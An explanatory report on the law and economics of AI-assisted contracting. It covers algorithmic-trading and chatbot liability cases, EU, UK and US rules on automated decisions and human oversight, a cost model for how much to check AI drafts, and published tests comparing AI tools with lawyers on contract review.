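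The majority then considered whether B2C2 had known of any mistake. Nobody at B2C2 took part in the trades, so the judges examined what Boonen knew from the time of programming until the trades. The test was whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the fallback price, and had set it to take advantage of such a party. The court accepted that Boonen had mainly wanted to keep the program running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened.

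Boonen recognised the problem when he saw the trades the next morning and emailed Quoine about a "major Quoine database breakdown", but the contracts had already been formed. The majority stressed that the parties had chosen to trade through algorithms and had not bargained for a right to review the results. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract but lost its claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust. The court left the amount of damages to be decided later.

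Judge Jonathan Mance dissented, writing that "computers are outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked what a person who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. He thought a court should be able to set them aside if it was obvious at once that something had gone badly wrong and no outsider had since relied on them. His approach seems fairer on these facts, since Boonen saw the problem immediately. The majority's approach gives more certainty to traders who may resell within seconds what they bought.

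Article 8 of the UN model law might not settle the disagreement. The customers could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market price, but whether B2C2 "should have known" this depends on whether a judge imagines a person watching the trades as they happened.

Under the majority's approach, a company that lets AI agree contracts and relies on next-day review or sample audits should negotiate a short period in which either side can withdraw.

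The ruling is harder to apply to generative AI because B2C2's program was deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output. Boonen had chosen the number in the code, whereas nobody chooses each price or clause that a language model proposes. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose knowledge should count instead. The employee who wrote the playbook and set the negotiating limits seems a better candidate than the vendor's engineers, who know nothing about the deal. UNCITRAL considered making a rule on this but left the question to judges.

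### Air Canada's chatbot

A company can also be liable for what its AI tells customers about a contract. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death in November 2022. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow applications after travel.

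Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied for the reduction within a week of the first booking. Air Canada did not grant it, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, an inaccurate or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

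With the reduction, the flights would have cost $979.48, so Moffatt received $650.88 in damages. Interest of $36.14 and tribunal fees of $125 brought the total to $812.02.

Evidence of checking could have mattered more to this claim than to a contract claim. If Air Canada had tested the chatbot's answers against its fare rules, it might have argued that it took reasonable care, but it gave the tribunal no information about the chatbot. It also did not supply the contract terms it relied on. The decision does not bind courts, and neither side had a lawyer, so it is weak authority for a dispute in which a company documents its testing or proves a clear limitation of liability. The tribunal's rejection of the argument that a chatbot is responsible for itself is still persuasive, and it fits how UETA and the UN model law treat software.

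### Automated decisions about individuals

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires human involvement in some contracting decisions. Article 22 applies when a company makes a decision about an individual solely by automated means and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A refusal of credit is the standard example. The EU's Court of Justice interprets the article as a general ban, so a company can break it even if the individual never objects.

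The ban has three exceptions. A company may automate the decision if this is necessary to make or perform a contract with the individual, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the individual explicitly consents. When a company relies on the contract or consent, it must let the individual obtain human intervention, put their case and contest the decision. It must meet stricter conditions if it uses sensitive data, such as health records.

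Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a bank that can show automation is necessary for its loan agreements has to provide a person only when an applicant asks for one. A bank that uses automation only because it is cheaper may not meet that test, and would then need a person to take part before each decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article so that automation could count as necessary even where a person could have made the decision. The amendments to EU AI law published in July 2026 did not change the GDPR.

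Article 22 does not cover decisions about companies, though it can protect a sole trader. An AI redline of a supplier's NDA falls outside the article even if the document names several employees, because the tool makes no decision about them.

Companies cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee click "approve". Guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require meaningful oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. Review by a credit officer who sees only a score and may not depart from it would fail this test. The guidelines don't set a minimum review time per case or a minimum rate at which reviewers must disagree with the system.

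The Court of Justice's 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment concerned a German credit agency that produced scores but did not itself decide on loans. The court held that calculating a score is already an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. In the case before the court, a low score almost always led the lender to refuse the loan. A company's human review may therefore fail to satisfy Article 22 if the reviewers nearly always follow the score.

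The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. Companies may now automate most significant decisions without showing that an exception applies, if they have another lawful ground for using the data. They must tell individuals about the decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data.

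The UK Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". To judge whether involvement is meaningful, a company must consider how much the decision depends on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour. Under the Act, a British phone company can refuse a customer automatically and offer a human review afterwards, while an EU phone company must first establish that an exception applies.

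### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates the AI system as well as the decision. Article 14 requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under Article 26, companies that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

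Neither article generally requires a person to approve every output in advance. The AI Act does require two people to verify identifications made by certain biometric systems, but that has little to do with contracts. A lender could arguably meet the Act's oversight duties with well-designed review by exception and still break the GDPR by refusing loans without human involvement.

The high-risk list in Annex III of the Act does not include ordinary contract review. The closest entry, on the administration of justice, covers AI that helps courts and similar bodies interpret and apply the law, not AI that a company's lawyers use to mark up a sales contract.

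Some neighbouring uses do appear:

- **Credit:** systems that assess an individual's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud. Payment terms for a corporate customer are outside this entry.
- **Insurance:** systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals' life and health policies, but not for a company's liability cover.
- **Employment:** systems that select job applicants or make decisions affecting the terms, promotion or termination of working relationships. Software that recommends ending an employee's contract is likely to qualify, while a tool that copies an agreed salary into a template probably is not.

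A listed system can be exempt from high-risk status if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not materially influence the decision. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles individuals.

These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation came into force on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for the systems in Annex III and August 2, 2028, for high-risk AI built into regulated products.

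The EU AI Act's transparency duties generally start on August 2, 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe. The EU has postponed some of the Act's requirements, but AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, confirms that the delay does not cover systems that interact directly with people. A sales chatbot that answers questions about contract terms must therefore identify itself as AI unless this is already obvious. The duty does not require an employee to check the chatbot's answers.

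### Colorado and California

In two US states, rules on automated decisions about individuals take effect on January 1, 2027. Colorado repealed its 2024 AI Act before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that the governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, although a legal challenge by x.AI could delay it.

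The new law covers technology that materially influences "consequential decisions" about consumers. The old Act applied that term to areas such as employment, lending, housing and insurance. The definition of automated technology, as quoted by the trade publication PPC Land, requires the use of personal data and a decision "concerning an individual", so negotiating a software licence with another company would not meet that definition.

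If automated decision-making technology contributes to an adverse decision, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires the company to explain the technology's role in plain language within 30 days. The consumer can correct inaccurate personal data and request "meaningful human review and reconsideration", according to the General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. The bill exempts software that only organises or summarises information for a human reviewer, unless it also produces something like a score or recommendation that materially influences the outcome.

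Colorado's law also voids contract clauses that compensate a party for its own discriminatory use of automated decision technology (Holland & Knight, 2026). A company that normally asks AI vendors for such protection may need to change its contract playbook.

California's regulations under its consumer privacy act cover decisions about lending, housing, education, health care and work. The work category includes independent contracting, so the regulations can apply when a company uses AI to choose freelancers or set their pay. A company must give notice before using the technology and generally let people opt out. For many decisions, it can replace the opt-out with an appeal to a person who has authority to overturn the result.

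Prior human review has a clearer legal benefit in California than in Colorado. According to the law firm ZwillGen, California's definition excludes systems whose outputs receive meaningful human review, while Colorado has no such blanket exclusion. For the review to qualify in California, reviewers must know how to interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information and have authority to change the decision. ZwillGen suggests that a Colorado company might still argue that its technology did not materially influence a decision if a person reviewed every output and the inputs behind it and exercised independent judgement. Whether that argument succeeded would depend on the facts.

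### When the law requires human review

The table shows how these rules apply to common contracting processes as of December 2026. "Only prudent" means that none of the laws above requires a person to review the output, although the company may have to bear the cost of an error.

| Process | Main rule | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents agree supply terms for two companies | UETA section 14 in most US states; Article 5 of the UN model law where enacted | Only prudent |
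| A salesperson sends an AI-drafted NDA to another company | Ordinary contract law | Only prudent |
| A lawyer uses AI to redline a customer's form | Lawyers' professional duties | Required before use, to a degree that depends on the tool and task |
| A chatbot explains contract terms to a consumer | Negligent misrepresentation in *Moffatt*; AI disclosure under the EU AI Act | Only prudent |
| An EU company automatically refuses an individual credit | GDPR Article 22 | On request under the contract or consent exception; required beforehand if no exception applies |
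| A UK company automatically refuses an individual credit | Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | On request; tighter limits for sensitive data |
| AI scores individuals for credit, prices their life or health insurance, or selects job applicants in the EU | EU AI Act Articles 14 and 26, from December 2, 2027 | Assigned human oversight required, but not prior review of every output; GDPR Article 22 may also apply |
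| AI materially influences a consequential decision about a Colorado consumer | SB 26-189, from January 1, 2027, unless delayed | On request after an adverse decision |
| AI decides on a loan, job or freelance contract for a Californian | California privacy regulations, from January 1, 2027 | Not required beforehand, but meaningful review takes the decision outside the rules; otherwise an opt-out or, in many cases, a human appeal |
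| AI extracts renewal dates from stored company contracts | None of these rules | Only prudent |

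## A cost model of checking AI work

The law leaves review of most contracts between companies to the companies themselves, so they have to weigh the cost of checking against the cost of the errors it would catch. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) sets out this trade-off in a short mathematical model. The model covers AI-assisted office work in general, and few legal departments have measured the quantities it needs, but it still shows which of those quantities matter most.

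### When checking pays

The model has four inputs, with all times in minutes:

- *q* is the AI's error rate, the share of drafts that contain an error that matters.
- *k* is the average time a reviewer takes to find an error when there is one.
- *R* is the time it takes to repair an error once the reviewer has found it.
- *c* is the cost of an escaped error, expressed as minutes of work. It is larger than *R*.

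Lijo assumes that a draft contains at most one such error, that a repaired draft is sound, and that the reviewer decides in advance how long to check. The model treats checking as a search, using a formula from a 1946 US Navy report. If the draft contains an error, a reviewer who checks for *V* minutes has a probability of 1 − exp(−*V*/*k*) of finding it. Each extra minute raises this probability by less than the one before. If *k* is 5, five minutes of checking finds 63% of errors, ten minutes finds 86% and fifteen finds 95%.

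The first minute is therefore the most productive. It finds an error with a probability of about *q*/*k*, the chance that the draft contains an error multiplied by the chance of finding it in that minute. Each error found saves *c* − *R*, because the company pays for a repair instead of for an escaped error. The minute is worth spending only if *q*(*c* − *R*)/*k* is greater than 1, which is the same as saying

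*q* > *k*/(*c* − *R*).

If the AI's error rate is below this threshold, even the first minute of checking takes more time than it saves, and the company should use the draft unchecked. In Lijo's example, *k* is 5, *R* is 10 and *c* is 600, so an escaped error loses the company ten hours of work. The threshold is 5/590, or 0.85%.

If the error rate is above the threshold, the reviewer should continue until another minute no longer pays. That happens when the share of drafts with an undetected error has fallen to 0.85%, after *k* × ln(*q*/threshold) minutes. For Lijo's example, the formula gives these results:

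| AI error rate | Best checking time per draft | Drafts with an escaped error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

In the model, a company that replaces a tool with a 10% error rate by one with a 1% error rate saves more than 11 minutes per draft, but just as many errors escape (last column), because the reviewer checks the better tool's drafts less. Fewer errors escape only when the tool is so good that nobody should check it. Before then, the company can reduce escaped errors by making errors easier to find, which lowers *k* and therefore the threshold.

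This result depends on the reviewer knowing the AI's true error rate, and it holds only approximately under other assumptions. For example, if the reviewer stops at the first error found, escapes are 0.60% for a tool with a 30% error rate and 0.84% for one with a 2% error rate, so slightly more errors get through with the more accurate tool. Lijo has not tested the prediction on people.

### How many clean audits are enough

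A company rarely knows its tool's error rate, so it has to audit some drafts thoroughly to find out. If it audits *n* randomly chosen drafts and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. To be that confident that the rate is below a given threshold, it therefore needs about 3/threshold clean drafts. The exact number is the smallest *n* for which (1 − threshold)^*n*, the chance that a tool with an error rate exactly at the threshold produces only clean drafts, is at most 5%. In Lijo's example, that number is 352. The ABA's Opinion 512 left out a sample size, which this rule provides.

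The required number varies greatly with the stakes. The second and third rows below use illustrative figures, not measurements:

| Agreement | *k* | *R* | *c* | Threshold | Clean audits needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lijo's example | 5 | 10 | 600 | 0.85% | 352 |
| Routine agreement | 5 | 5 | 60 | 9.1% | 32 |
| High-stakes agreement | 15 | 30 | 6,000 | 0.25% | About 1,190 |

An error in the routine agreement might be a wrong address for notices, which takes an hour to fix. If the AI makes such an error in 5% of drafts, the company spends 300 minutes fixing errors for every 100 unchecked agreements. Checking each agreement for one minute would take 100 minutes, find about one error and save about 50 minutes, so the company saves time by not checking.

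For the high-stakes agreement, the same 5% error rate would justify a 45-minute check. A company that signs 200 of these agreements a year would need six years to audit 1,190 of them, and its vendor would have changed the tool long before then. Lawyers therefore have to keep reading these agreements even if the tool is good enough, because the company cannot establish that it is.

Even a tool with half the threshold error rate can easily fail the audit. In Lijo's example, it has only a 22% chance of producing 352 clean drafts in a row. If the company plans the audit to tolerate one error, it needs about 560 drafts. The auditors must also find nearly every error. If they miss a fifth, the company needs about 440 clean drafts instead of 352.

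### Should a lawyer or the salesperson check?

Lijo's model has only one reviewer. The extension below, which compares a lawyer with a salesperson, is not Lijo's, and all its figures are illustrative.

To compare people with different pay, the costs have to be in money. Let *w* be the reviewer's cost per minute and *C* the cost of an escaped error in dollars. A reviewer then spends *wk* dollars on average to find an error that is present, and *wR* to repair it. The threshold, which is also the rate of escaped errors when checking pays, becomes

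*wk*/(*C* − *wR*).

Suppose the AI makes an error in 5% of contracts, an error that review misses costs $600, and a repair takes 10 minutes. The lawyer costs $3 a minute and takes 5 minutes on average to find an error, while the salesperson costs $1 a minute but takes 20 minutes.

| | Lawyer | Salesperson | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best checking time | 3.2 minutes | 7.8 minutes | None |
| Contracts with an escaped error | 2.6% | 3.4% | 5% |
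| Expected cost per contract | $26.13 | $28.27 | $30.00 |

The lawyer's $26.13 consists of $9.63 for checking, $0.71 for repairs and $15.79 for errors the lawyer misses. The lawyer is cheaper than the salesperson despite earning three times as much, because finding an error takes $15 of the lawyer's time and $20 of the salesperson's.

A lawyer's check is only $2.14 cheaper per contract than a salesperson's, and that figure leaves out the cost of sending the contract to the legal department. If the salesperson spends more than about two minutes emailing the draft and answering the lawyer's questions, or if a day's delay puts the sale at risk, the salesperson's check is cheaper.

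A longer wait for review is worth accepting when an error would cost more. If an escaped error costs $6,000, the expected cost is about $61 with the lawyer and $75 with the salesperson, so the lawyer remains the better choice as long as the wait costs less than $13. The expected cost of leaving the contract unchecked is $300, so having someone check it matters far more than which of the two does.

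The result also depends on how quickly the salesperson can search and which errors they can recognise. If a checklist or links to the relevant clauses halved the search time to 10 minutes, the salesperson's cost would fall to about $21, well below the lawyer's. But a salesperson may not recognise some errors, such as a missing exception to a confidentiality clause. If they could not recognise half the errors, only 2.5% of contracts would contain one they could find. This is below the 3.4% threshold at which the salesperson's check is worth its cost, leaving the company to choose between the lawyer and no review.

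So far, we have assumed that the reviewer weighs gains and losses as the company would. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to use AI and how carefully to check it, but who gains and loses less from the outcome than the employer does. Such a worker can rationally check less than is best for the employer, without being biased or misjudging the tool. Small differences in how well workers detect errors can also lead one to check and another not to check at all. Some workers produce worse results for their employer when the AI improves, because they hand it more work.

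In the $600 example, checking is worthwhile for a salesperson personally only if they would bear at least $410 of an error's cost. For a lawyer, the figure is $330. A salesperson who earns commission on signature, and may have left by the time the error surfaces, probably bears very little of the cost. A lawyer has professional duties and a reputation for careful work to protect. This difference in incentives may be a better reason to send contracts to lawyers than the $2.14, although a company could also hold sales teams responsible for errors in the contracts they send.

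### What happens when reviewers trust the tool too much

Reviewers also have to rely on an estimate of how often the AI is wrong. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who underestimates the error rate tenfold saves about 12 minutes per draft but lets through ten times as many errors. Once the losses from those errors are included, the company is about 33 minutes worse off per draft. A reviewer who overestimates the error rate tenfold wastes only about 7 minutes. These figures apply when the true error rate is above 8.5%, but in general, too much trust makes the work look faster and leaves more errors in it.

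Lijo tested this with an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, as the reviewer instead of a person. It checked short financial briefs, each with nine figures taken from companies' regulatory filings. Lijo had planted a wrong figure in some of them. The reviewer could look up the correct figures one at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes lost and each error that got through as 10 hours lost. Checking all nine figures therefore took 27 minutes and was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of the briefs contained an error.

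In the main comparison, 30% of the 40 briefs contained an error. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, it looked up figures in every brief and no error escaped. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it looked up no figures in 29 of the briefs, and a wrong figure remained in 22.5% of all 40. The false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief, but escaped errors added 135 minutes.

The reviewer was still as good at recognising errors, and it corrected the wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed it. It checked too little because it had been given the wrong error rate. If the true rate had been 3%, skipping the check would have been cheaper. Lijo also tried telling the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, but in 26 of 40 briefs it described the 3% as unverified and then checked nothing. A company whose vendor advertises 97% accuracy should therefore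 measure the error rate on its own contracts and give reviewers that figure, since a warning to be careful may not be enough.

The experiment supports only part of the model. Lijo tested one AI reviewer, whose instructions stated the costs, and says the results do not apply directly to people. All the errors were wrong figures that nine lookups were certain to expose, which makes the task much easier than finding an unusual clause in a long contract. Unlike the model's ideal worker, the reviewer checked either everything or nothing in 96% of the reviews where it knew the true error rate, even though a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors. Because the full checks caught every error, the experiment could not test whether escaped errors stay constant as the AI improves.

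A side result illustrates the audit rule. The smaller model that wrote the drafts, Claude Haiku 5.5, made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs, so its error rate was probably below 2.1%, less than the 4.5% at which checking becomes worth its cost. The larger model's review of those drafts corrected nothing and cost more than twice as much as having the larger model write the briefs alone.

### How contracts depart from the model

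Errors of omission are the most serious problem for the model. It assumes that a few more minutes always give the reviewer a reasonable chance of finding an error, but the reviewer has to reread the contract to find an omission, so *k* might be 60 minutes instead of 5.

Suppose the AI misses something important in 2% of contracts, and the other figures match Lijo's example. The threshold for omissions is then 10%, so looking for them is not worthwhile. The omissions in all 2% of contracts escape, in addition to the 0.85% of contracts with an escaped visible error. If an escaped error caused a loss of 6,000 minutes instead of 600, the threshold would fall to 1% and rereading the contracts would be worthwhile. A company can easily underestimate *k*, because its records omit the errors its reviewers never found.

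The model is easier to adapt to several errors in one contract. If the errors are independent and each has its own cost, the average number of errors per contract can replace *q*. For a tool that makes errors in 5% of contracts, with three in each of those, the average is 0.15 per contract, and the best checking time in Lijo's example rises from about 9 minutes to 14. But errors often share a cause, such as an old template, in which case a reviewer who finds one should keep looking for longer than planned. The model does not allow for this.

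One cause can also produce errors in many contracts. Suppose the tool misreads one playbook rule and gets 10% of the company's agreements wrong in the same way. A random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one of them, and the company can then search for the others. For errors like this, the model underestimates the value of a sample audit. But if a single data breach triggers the same faulty liability clause in hundreds of contracts, the company faces all the claims at once, and an average cost per contract understates that risk. Correlated errors also weaken the audit rule, which treats each clean draft as independent evidence. A company that audits 352 NDAs from one template learns much less about its other templates than about that one.

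A company also learns little from an audit about contracts unlike those in the sample. Suppose a tool is wrong on 0.5% of the company's own forms and 20% of its customers' forms. An audit of the company's forms might show an error rate below the 0.85% threshold. If customers' forms later make up a tenth of the work, the overall error rate will be 2.45%, almost three times the threshold. Format can matter too. Williams warns that the results of a test on clean text do not carry over to a 500-page scanned record.

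Auditing each type of contract separately is the obvious remedy, but some types will pass by luck if there are many types and each audit is small. Lijo gives the example of a tool that is right 80% of the time on every type of task. If a company tests ten drafts of each type and stops checking the types with at least nine correct, about 38% of the types will pass by chance. The tool will appear 93% accurate on those types, although its true accuracy is 80%. The company can correct this by retesting those types on new drafts.

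Lijo also proposes a measure that does not depend on the cost model. The company does some of the work with AI and some without, and auditors check the finished documents without knowing which ones involved AI. The company then divides the time saved per document by the increase in escaped errors per document. If AI saves 18 minutes per contract and lets through three more errors per hundred contracts, it saves 18/0.03, or 600 minutes, for each additional escaped error. The tool is worth using if an escaped error costs the company less than 600 minutes of staff time. The company still has to estimate the cost of an error, which Lijo did not measure, and the auditors have to look for omissions as well as visible errors.

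### Does checking cancel the savings?

Some legal commentators doubt that AI saves lawyers any time once they have checked its work properly. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that as AI makes legal work more efficient, lawyers have a correspondingly greater need to verify the output by hand, so the net value is often negligible. Yuvaraj reasons that AI models have no direct connection to the facts, users cannot see how the models reach their answers, and lawyers have strict duties of honesty and accuracy. In a later commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), Yuvaraj calls the claim a hypothesis and applies it to research, drafting and document review.

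In an example from Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, an AI tool does ten hours of legal research and returns 25 citations. The lawyer has to confirm that each case exists and supports the point, which by the article's guess could take eight hours or more.

Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) replies that Yuvaraj has no timings to support the claim and that Yuvaraj devotes only one paragraph to transactional and in-house lawyers. It adds that lawyers already check the work of junior colleagues and that editing a reasonable draft is faster than starting from a blank page. The criticism of the evidence is fair, though Slaw gives no timings either.

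In Lijo's model, the need for checking grows more slowly than Yuvaraj suggests. When an escaped error becomes ten times as costly, the best checking time rises by only about 2.3 × *k*, or 12 minutes if *k* is 5. For the high-stakes agreement, where *k* is 15 and the AI has a 5% error rate, the lawyer should check for 45 minutes. If the work takes three hours without AI, the company still saves more than two hours. But if the lawyer has to reread the contract to find errors and *k* is 60, the best checking time is 96 minutes, so the tool saves nothing on a contract that takes 90 minutes to review without AI. Yuvaraj's claim is therefore most plausible where finding an error takes nearly as long as doing the work. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) similarly distinguishes low-stakes tasks, where verification is light, from core legal work, where it is heavy.

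The best available figures on the cost of review come from *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks include legal work, but the published times are averages over all occupations. A human expert took 404 minutes per task, at a cost of $361, while an expert assessing the AI's work took 109 minutes, at a cost of $86. GPT-5 worked about 90 times faster than the expert, but experts preferred its work to the human version only 39% of the time. If an expert reviews each result and redoes those that fall short from scratch, the work goes only 1.12 times as fast as without AI. Asking the model to try again after each failure raises this to 1.39 times.

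Lijo points out that a failed draft may need only a small repair, so the true figure could be higher. But if an expert spends 109 minutes reviewing every result, the work can be at most about 3.6 times as fast, even if every draft is perfect. A company can exceed that limit only if its reviewers work faster or review fewer results.

These figures support Yuvaraj's claim that checking cancels the savings, but only for weak tools. With GPT-4o, an older model whose work experts preferred only 12.5% of the time, review and repairs made the work slower than without AI. The claim does not hold in general, since GPT-5 still came out slightly ahead and newer models produce better work. The comparison is also somewhat biased against AI because it leaves out review of the human expert's work. If reviewing a colleague's draft would also take 109 minutes, the limit rises from 3.6 to about 4.5. But *GDPval*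 calculated these speeds instead of timing the full process, assumed that reviewers notice every failure, and left out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which experts said made up about 3% of GPT-5's failures.

Another reply to Yuvaraj is that software can speed up checking by showing the evidence for each answer. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *To Believe or Not To Believe* by asking 162 members of the public to judge AI answers about science articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. People who had the full article took 46 seconds per answer, and those who saw three relevant passages took 33 seconds with similar accuracy. If passages reduced *k* by the same 28% in Lijo's example, a reviewer checking a tool with a 5% error rate would need 7.6 minutes instead of 8.9, and escaped errors would fall from 0.85% to 0.61%.

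A third group saw an AI-written explanation of each answer and took only 25 seconds, but accepted 86.5% of the answers when only about 70% were correct. They caught fewer of the wrong answers than either other group. A contract tool is therefore safer if it shows the clause itself rather than a paragraph arguing that the clause is acceptable.

Passages probably help much less with omissions, because the software in the experiment chose passages by their similarity to the AI's answer. If a contract tool reports the liability cap and misses the exception in a schedule, a search of this kind may return only the clause containing the cap.

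Two smaller studies give further reason for caution. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 researchers used a tool that matched each claim in an AI answer with evidence from the source. They trusted the AI less than when they had ordinary citations, but edited its text in much the same way, partly because they were short of time. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) included legal documents in a test with eight people, who said that its source passages contained the right amount of information 82% of the time. This rating reflects their opinion of the passages and doesn't show whether they caught more errors.

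Sampling offers larger savings where the stakes are low. A company with 2,000 routine agreements a year would spend about 167 hours giving each one a five-minute check. Auditing 32 of them for 20 minutes each would take under 11 hours, and if the audit found no errors, the company could stop checking the rest. Repeating the audit every quarter, in case the tool or the contracts had changed, would take about 43 hours a year.

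## Tests of AI and lawyers on the same contract tasks

To apply the cost model, a company needs an error rate for its tool. Most published error rates come from tests in which AI tools, and sometimes lawyers, work on the same documents. The organisers choose a set of contracts and have experienced lawyers write an answer key. They count the problems in the key that each participant finds and the false alarms each one raises.

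### Precision and recall

Suppose a contract has ten clauses and the answer key lists four as problems. A tool flags five clauses, three of which are on the list. Its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is 3/5, or 60%. Its recall, the share of the listed problems that it found, is 3/4, or 75%. A tool that flagged all ten clauses would have perfect recall but only 40% precision. Many tests combine the two in an F-score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 67% in this example.

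The F-score counts false alarms and missed problems equally, but missed problems are harder for a reviewer to catch. The reviewer can quickly read and dismiss the two clauses flagged by mistake. To find the missed problem, the reviewer has to read the five clauses that the tool did not flag.

Written answers need a different grading method. For *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (Enguehard, Van Ermengem et al., 2025), researchers from Amazon and the contract software vendor Robin AI asked four lawyers how they grade an answer about a contract. The lawyers split it into assertions, check whether each is correct and relevant, and then look for important points that are missing. The researchers had an AI model grade answers the same way.

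In one of their examples, the question was about the payment terms in a services agreement. The answer contained two correct and relevant points and one irrelevant one, and it omitted the supplier's right to suspend services if the customer pays late. Its precision and recall are both 67%, but its factual correctness is 100% because nothing in it is false, so a vendor could truthfully advertise it as fully accurate.

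On Robin AI's own contracts, the AI grader's scores for relevance and completeness had a correlation of only 0.37 with the lawyers' scores. Many newer tests also use AI graders, so small differences between tools in those tests mean little.

### Finding clauses and problems

Vendors ran the early comparisons. LawGeex, which sold contract review software, tested its product against experienced lawyers on five contracts with 153 paragraphs. The software was 94% accurate and the lawyers averaged 85%, according to Above the Law's *Study Confirms* (2018). General-purpose language models have since replaced specialised software in most tests.

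Onit, another vendor of legal software, tested large language models and lawyers on ten procurement contracts in *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2024). Each participant received a playbook and judged whether each contract met the playbook's standards. The answer key was the majority view of a group of senior lawyers.

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | Minutes per contract |
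|---|---|---|---|
| Outsourced reviewers | 93% | 82% | 201 |
| Junior lawyers | 88% | 85% | 56 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 84% | 91% | 5 |
| GPT-4, earlier version | 96% | 72% | 2 |

The two versions of GPT-4 have similar F-scores, 87% and 82%, but the earlier one missed 28% of the problems and the later one 9%. A company that compared only the F-scores would overlook this threefold difference.

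The senior lawyers agreed with each other less than the junior lawyers or the outsourced reviewers did. Some of the "errors" in the table may therefore be defensible opinions. The test also can't show whether AI is as good as a senior lawyer, since the senior lawyers supplied the answers.

Martin and colleagues also scored whether participants could point to the passage behind each finding, which a reviewer must do before redlining it. All participants did worse on this task. The later GPT-4 located 58% of the relevant passages, the junior lawyers 54%, and the outsourced reviewers 67%. Onit acknowledged that missing passages could limit a model's ability to mark up a contract on its own. The study tested 2023 models, so it is now mainly useful for its method.

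Extracting clauses is a simpler task, and the one most like the back-office job of collecting renewal dates. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 102 commercial contracts, with 4,128 questions about 41 types of clause, such as "What is the renewal term after the initial term expires?" For 70% of the questions, the contract had no such clause and the right answer was "no related clause".

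GPT-4.1 was close to the top, with an F-score of 64%. Together with a second published score that gives more weight to recall, this implies a recall of about 69% and a precision of about 60%. These figures look low for a simple task because the scoring was strict, counting an answer as a miss unless it quoted every word the annotators had marked. The model wrongly answered "no related clause" in only about 7% of the cases where a clause existed. Most of its other misses were incomplete quotations, which still show a reviewer where to look.

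If the same 7% applied to renewal clauses, and a company had 5,000 contracts that each contained one, the tool would wrongly report no clause in 350 of them, and the company would have to reread those.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly answered "no related clause" in 1% of cases, but its implied precision was 38%, because it often quoted a clause when the contract had no relevant one. Liu and colleagues suggest that most of the models are comparable to junior legal assistants, but their test had no human participants.

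A test with a late-2026 model shows that judging a clause is much harder than finding one. In *XLaw-JP-27B*, Shin (2026) gave models a business scenario and one clause proposed by the other side, and asked for the risks, the points to negotiate and better wording. The clauses came from Japanese government model contracts, and the answer key came from the official commentary on those contracts. Claude Opus 5.5 covered 47.5% of the points in the key. When Shin asked it to write whole contracts from a list of agreed terms, it implemented 97.8% of the terms correctly.

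In a review, the model has to work out what matters without a list of terms the contract must contain. One of the clauses, in a trademark licence, required the licensee to get consent before using similar marks. The commentary explains that misuse by the licensee can let anyone apply to cancel the trademark. Opus found this risk. Shin's own, much smaller model did not mention it, but a salesperson would have no reason to doubt that model's review, which fluently discussed missing royalties and an unclear term.

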